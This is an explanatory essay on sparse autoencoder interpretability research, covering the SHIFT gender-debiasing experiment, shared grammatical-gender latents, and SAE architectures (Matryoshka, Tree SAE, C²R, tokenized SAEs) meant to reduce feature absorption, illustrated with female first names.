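In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing gender latents changes a classifier's behavior. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4%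 of the time.

Marks and colleagues then applied a method they call SHIFT. They found the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's decisions, looked at what activated each one, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 latents to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%, and the answers now matched gender only 54.0% of the time, close to chance. Removing 55 random latents had almost no effect.

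They also retrained the classifier on the same biased data after removing the latents. Its accuracy on profession rose to 93.1%, and its answers matched gender 52.0% of the time. It could have relearned gender if the remaining activations still made gender easy to use. In Gemma 2 2B, removing 43 latents raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 95.0%.

#### Were ten token latents enough?

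A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this task is too easy to demonstrate the value of SAEs. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE placed just after the embedding, where the model has not yet combined a token with its context. Removing only those ten was nearly as effective as removing all 55. The table gives the results for Pythia-70M, including the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

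| What researchers removed | Accuracy on profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| All 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 latents after the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words in the training text | 93.7% | 89.2% |

For the last row, the post's author deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biographies and trained a new classifier at layer 1. The same approach gave 86.5% at layer 4, the layer used in the original experiment. That is below the 93.1% SHIFT reached with retraining, but a user who can choose the layer could match SHIFT by deleting words.

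*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar pattern, with 86% accuracy using only the SAE after the embedding and 88% using SAEs throughout the model. However, a single SAE of a newer design at layer 4 reached 90%. The embedding latents are therefore sufficient for most of the improvement but not necessary for it.

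In a reply to the post, Samuel Marks agreed with the main criticism. He still counted the experiment as evidence that SHIFT works as intended, because the ablations could have left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn it, and they did not. But he accepted that the simpler method of deleting words did about as well. He worried that SHIFT might succeed here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever that method fails. He saw "very weak evidence" from the experiments without embedding latents that SHIFT would work more generally, and called for tests on other tasks. He also noted that SHIFT can expose a misleading correlation that nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing what to delete.

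The criticism makes the result more interesting for the question of a shared direction. Latents just after the embedding can respond only to the token itself, so much of the gender information the classifier used came through latents for particular words. Each of these latents covered only a small part of the concept, but together they had a large effect.

But SHIFT removes whole latents, including their word-specific parts, so it cannot show whether they affected the classifier through a common gender direction or through separate ones. Projecting only ĝ out of the ten latents' decoder directions would distinguish these possibilities. The experiment also provides little evidence about first names, because the post's author left them in the text when deleting gendered words and still got an accurate classifier. Finally, the experiment tests a classifier trained on the language model's activations,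 and this classifier may use information that the model ignores in its own predictions.

### Latents for grammatical gender

Other SAEs do have latents for gender that cannot depend on one word, or even one language. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also trained probes to detect grammatical properties, such as gender, number and tense, in sentences from 23 languages. For each property and language, they selected the 32 latents that most influenced the probe.

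Up to half of these latents were the same across languages. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it grammatically. Removing every selected latent that at least two languages shared lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter of these latents with the widest and strongest influence across languages lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small set of general latents accounted for most of the drop.

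This is much better evidence of a shared representation than the SHIFT experiment, because a latent that responds to gender in many languages must respond to many different tokens. The drop in accuracy is less surprising, though, because the researchers chose the latents for their influence on those same probes.

Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also tested the model's own output. While Llama 3 translated sentences, they set one latent to a multiple of its highest normal activation. This often changed the translation, for example by replacing a feminine pronoun with a masculine one, and usually left other grammatical properties unchanged. For some properties, changing one latent was not enough, and some interventions produced garbled text. They had to adjust the strength of the intervention for each property and language.

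They also noticed that some latents that strongly affected the probes had much less effect on the text the model wrote. Tiwari and colleagues measured the same gap for truthfulness. Here it appears in latents that plainly represent a general concept.

Grammatical gender is also different from the gender associated with a name. It is partly conventional, and the same noun can be masculine in one language and feminine in another. Adjectives and pronouns may have to agree with it, so a single general representation would be useful in many places. The gender of an English first name mainly affects a few later words, such as "she" or "husband". The grammatical latents show that a model can use a shared representation of gender and that an SAE can find it, but "Mary" and "Sarah" may still influence those later words through separate mechanisms.

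## Can an SAE be trained to keep the shared concept in one latent?

Ordinary training does little to preserve an SAE's latent for female names once each name has its own latent. Researchers have therefore changed the architecture or the loss to keep general latents, mostly because they wanted to prevent feature splitting and absorption. They usually measure success using the first letter of a word as the shared concept, and no published test of these methods appears to use first names.

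### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might consist of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 8,192, and so on up to the full width. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the design. Training adds up the losses of all the dictionaries:

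loss = Σ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ·Sₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. Researchers can fix the sizes m in advance or draw them at random for each batch.

The smallest dictionary has fewer latents than there are names, so names have to share latents. Suppose an SAE has six latents for Mary, Sarah, John and David, and the first two must also reconstruct the names without the other four. The table compares three ways to use the six latents. All three reconstruct the names perfectly with the full dictionary.

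| First two latents | Other latents | Average error of the first two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Sarah and David | 2.5 |
| Pure gender directions, g and −g | The four identity directions | 4 |
| Female and male latents that include some identity | A correction for each name | 2 |

With a small sparsity penalty, the last option has the lowest loss, so nesting favors a latent for female names. Nesting also favors keeping that latent active on "Mary" after "Mary" gets its own latent, because otherwise the small dictionary's error on "Mary" would rise from 2 to 5.

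The advantage of female and male latents over latents for individual names grows with the number of names. With 50 names of each gender, the average error is 4.9 with two latents for individual names and 3.92 with the best female and male latents.

But the smallest dictionary has to represent all text, not just names. Suppose again that 1% of tokens are first names. A latent for female names would then account for about 0.1% of the total squared length of the activations. In a dictionary of 128 latents, other concepts would probably account for more and take all the places. In one of 2,048, the average latent can't account for more than 0.05%, so a latent for female names has a good chance of being learned. Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small fit this estimate, since the one with 1,536 latents has a latent for female names and pronouns.

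*C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All had 65,536 latents, with about 100 active per token. Averaged over five training runs, the absorption score was 0.191 for the BatchTopK SAEs and 0.036 for the Matryoshka SAEs. *C2R* also measured how well the model predicts the next token when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. A score of 1 means predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 means they are as bad as with the activations set to zero. The Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly lower at layer 12 (0.9597 against 0.9621) but slightly higher at layer 20 (0.9727 against 0.9706), so nesting does not always make reconstruction worse.

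### Why a small dictionary is not a clean remedy

Training a narrower SAE might avoid splitting gender across names, but it can cause feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. The female latent that performed best in the table is an example of hedging.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with a single-latent SAE. In their artificial data, a general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific feature in a fifth of those. The latent should have represented only the general feature, but its cosine similarity with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the general one. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative component of the second feature.

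Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption leaves the general latent's decoder correct but changes which inputs make the latent fire. Hedging also gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, whereas absorption gets worse as it gets wider.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that component. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this measure was much higher for SAEs with at most 4,096 latents than for larger ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents.

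In one case, a single added latent learned to respond to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Adding a "Mary" latent to a narrow SAE could similarly remove some of "Mary" from a latent for female names.

#### Balancing the two problems

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of each specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore weighted each dictionary's loss separately so that the two effects could cancel.

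This worked almost perfectly in an artificial example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, when the inner dictionary's loss had a weight of 0.25. It worked less well when some specific features were more common than others. At the best single weight, the general latent still contained a little of the most common specific feature and was partly suppressed by the rarest. First names vary widely in frequency, so a latent for female names could contain some of "Mary" and fire too weakly on "Teresa".

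The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and ten training runs per setting. The best overall results came from giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. These SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting and on tests of how well a few latents can detect a concept. They also kept absorption low.

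### Keeping a core of useful latents

Even a Matryoshka SAE may learn different general latents each time a researcher trains it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tries to find the ones worth keeping by repeating a cycle:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE and look only at the latents in its smallest dictionary.
2. Score each latent by its activation times the effect that a small change along its decoder direction would have on the language model's prediction error.
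3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Start a new SAE in which every nested dictionary includes this core. The core latents keep their encoder directions, and everything else starts afresh.

After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores. As a check, the researchers trained another SAE with a random core of the same size. Training drove the random core's activity towards zero, while the selected core stayed active.

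New SAEs built around the 197 core latents matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including absorption. The main drawback is the repeated training. The core latents are also exempt from the sparsity limit, so more latents are active in total, though a version that applied the limit to them showed similar trends. At the lowest L0 values, the latents were much harder for language models to describe.

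Under the scoring rule, a latent for female first names is unlikely to be in such a core. The paper suggests combining a latent's scores over many tokens by taking their 99th percentile, which is zero for any latent that fires on less than 1% of tokens. The latent labeled "female names" at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small fires on only 0.22% of tokens, so it would score zero however much it mattered when it fired. A latent that also covered pronouns might qualify, like the one at width 1,536, which fires on 1.5% of tokens.

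### Trees of latents

Nesting encourages general latents but does not record which specific latents belong to them. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built these links into the architecture. Each specific latent, or child, has a parent in a more general layer, and it can fire only when its parent does:

f*(child) = f(child) if f*(parent) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here f is the latent's usual activation and f* is the activation the SAE uses. If the "Mary" and "Sarah" latents are children of a female latent, the female latent has to fire on both names, so the "Mary" latent can't replace it on "Mary".

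The rule still holds when the parent fires very weakly and the child supplies nearly all of the gender component. A loss like the one for nested dictionaries discourages this. The top layer has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the top two layers together, and so on. A parent that contributes almost nothing makes the early reconstructions worse.

Cao and colleagues found that links between activations alone can be misleading. One parent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. They therefore propose a further condition. Let c be the direction of a linear probe trained to detect when the child fires. The score for the pair is

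min(c·d_child, c·d_parent)

so it is high only if both decoder directions point towards the child's concept. For "Mary" in the shared dictionary, the values are 0.89 for the name latent and 0.45 for the female latent, so the pair scores 0.45. The political latent's supposed parent scored much lower than the parents of genuine time words.

The researchers trained their SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than ordinary TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active latents. Their reconstruction was better than that of both. They also contained more parent–child pairs in which both directions were among the five closest to the probe. This is partly expected, since the researchers designed the training to produce such pairs.

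The main drawback is that more latents are dead, meaning they never fire, because a child is useless if its parent is inactive. During training, the method moves dead children to parents with a large accumulated error. Halfway through training, it attaches the remaining dead latents to a root that counts as always active.

A "Mary" latent attached to that root behaves like an ordinary latent and can absorb gender as before. The method also assigns children by error rather than meaning, so the parent of "Mary" could just as well represent first names in general, or religion. The paper uses female names to explain absorption, with a general latent that fails to activate on "Lily", but only as a hypothetical example.

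### A penalty across many tokens

The usual sparsity penalties apply to one token at a time, and on a single token the names-only dictionary always has the lower penalty. Jin and colleagues instead compute each latent's penalty over a whole batch of tokens, as the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The total penalty is then lower when one latent is used many times than when many latents are used once each.

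The table gives the total penalty for both dictionaries under each way of counting, for a batch in which each of 50 female names occurs once.

| Dictionary | Summed activation | Cost over the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 50 + 100 = 150 | √50 + 100 ≈ 107 |
| Names-only | 50·√5 ≈ 112 | 50·√5 ≈ 112 |

The names-only dictionary has the lower summed activation, but the shared dictionary has the lower loss over the batch. This happens only with at least 18 names, because with fewer, the female latent adds more to the loss than it removes.

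Applying such a penalty to every pair of latents would also merge concepts that have nothing to do with each other. The method, called C²R, therefore weights the penalty by how similar two decoder directions are:

penalty = (1/K)·Σ ρᵢ²·(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

K is the number of latents, and zᵢ lists the activations of latent i over the batch. Latent j has the decoder direction most similar to that of latent i, and ρᵢ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. Without this weighting, the prediction score fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

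The weighting should make the penalty better at keeping names within an existing female latent than at creating one. Suppose an SAE has a female latent with direction g, but the "Mary" latent has absorbed gender. Their cosine is 0.45, so the penalty has a weight of 0.2. If there is no female latent, the closest direction to "Mary" is another female name, with a cosine of 0.2 and a weight of 0.04. If identity is eight units long instead of two, that weight falls to about 0.0002, so the penalty may barely respond to a weak gender component.

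The results for first letters are good. The table shows averages over five training runs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. OrtSAE is an earlier method that only pushes similar decoder directions apart. The last column gives each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, averaged over all latents.

| SAE | Absorption | Prediction score | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.33 |
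| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.19 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.10 |

C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption without measurably worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs remove more but reconstruct slightly less well. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the uncertainty of the runs. At layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, C²R reduced absorption from 0.147 to 0.041, compared with 0.035 for the Matryoshka SAE. A stronger penalty reduced absorption further on Gemma but lowered the prediction score to 0.952.

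The low cosines in the last column do not show that shared concepts have moved into their own latents. The identity-only dictionary, which loses gender entirely, also has decoder directions at right angles and a C²R penalty of zero. Its only disadvantage is its reconstruction error, which is small if few tokens are names.

#### One latent for both sides

The AbsTopK design by Zhu and colleagues keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one latent can represent both male and female. In one example, a latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

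For names, this would replace the latents for g and −g with one. It would not remove the incentive to merge gender with identity, because "Mary" would still need two active latents instead of one. In tests by Jin and colleagues, AbsTopK had less absorption than TopK (0.141 against 0.268), and adding C²R lowered it to 0.085. But language models' descriptions of AbsTopK latents were less accurate than those of TopK latents (0.68 against 0.88).

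### Moving the token into a table

The other methods try to stop name latents from taking over gender. Tokenized SAEs try to make name latents unnecessary. Dooms and Wilhelm add the vector that their lookup table stores for the current token t to the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

The encoder stays the same. The table supplies what is typical of the token, so the latents only have to represent what the context adds. Each table entry starts training as a scaled-down copy of the model's activation for its token without any context.

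At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, this gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, training reached the ordinary SAE's final quality 6 to 10 times sooner. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, reconstructions at layer 12 increased the model's prediction error by 4.5% instead of the ordinary SAE's 7.6%. The table roughly doubles the memory an SAE needs but adds only 3% to 5% to the training time per step.

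The researchers also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE each latent came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average complexity rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. They call these ratings preliminary because the sample is small.

None of this gives gender its own latent. In the four-name example, the table entry for "Mary" would be g + 2u_Mary, the entire activation vector, leaving nothing for the latents to represent. Gender would move from the decoder directions of the name latents into the table.

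An SAE could still learn a gender latent for the part of the gender component that varies with context. Suppose the gender component of every name shifts by +0.3 near "nurse". A latent with direction g could supply this shift, but it would fire on both "John" and "Mary" near "nurse" and on neither in a neutral sentence. It would represent a feminine context and would not distinguish female names from male ones.

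The table makes the shared part easier to look for because every single-token name has an entry, so a researcher could run the labelled tests on hundreds of names without first finding their latents. Similar tokens tend to have similar entries. But because the entries start from the model's own activations, a successful test might show little more than a probe on those activations would. Dooms and Wilhelm leave a closer study of the table to future work.

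### Scores that involve gender

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from first letters, which are an easier case than concepts like gender. Every word has a first letter, so a latent for "starts with S" is useful throughout a text, while a latent for female names helps with well under 1% of tokens. A method could therefore preserve all 26 letter latents and still have no latent for gender.

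*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, includes two that come closer. One, spurious correlation removal, turns the SHIFT experiment on professors and nurses into a score for how much removing a limited number of latents reduces the classifier's reliance on the unwanted property. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, BatchTopK scored 0.035, C²R 0.105 and Matryoshka 0.117.

A higher score suggests that fewer latents hold the unwanted property, as we would expect from a shared gender latent. But biographies are full of pronouns, and a good latent for "she" and "her" could raise the score without responding to any name. The earlier SHIFT results also showed that ten latents for particular tokens could account for most of the effect. The test itself may also be less clear than it seems. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with heavier weights on the inner dictionaries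 scored better on it, while those with lighter weights scored better on a related test that should measure the same thing. They could not fully explain the disagreement.

The other test is RAVEL, which asks whether a researcher can change one attribute of an entity without changing the rest. Jin and colleagues give continent and gender as examples of its attributes. The score is the average of two rates:

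score = ½·(how often the target attribute changes + how often the others stay the same)

In principle, this could distinguish the two dictionaries. With the shared dictionary, a researcher could replace the female latent with the male one and leave the name unchanged, which would score 1. With the names-only dictionary, the only way to change the gender of "Mary" is to replace the "Mary" latent with another name's latent, such as "John". That also changes everything else about the name, so the score could be as low as 0.5.

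On this test, C²R did about as well as the BatchTopK baseline, although it had much less absorption. The distilled Matryoshka SAEs did as well as or better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. Neither paper reports gender separately, and good results on geography could hide a failure on gender in the average over attributes. Still, the C²R result suggests that reducing absorption of first letters does not necessarily make other attributes easier to control.

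A researcher could test this directly by picking, for each type of SAE, the latent that best separates female from male names in a training set, then counting how many new female names activate it. The SAEs should have the same width and L0, because both affect splitting. If a new design passed this test, the labelled tests on the decoder directions of its name latents should give worse results, as in the shared dictionary.
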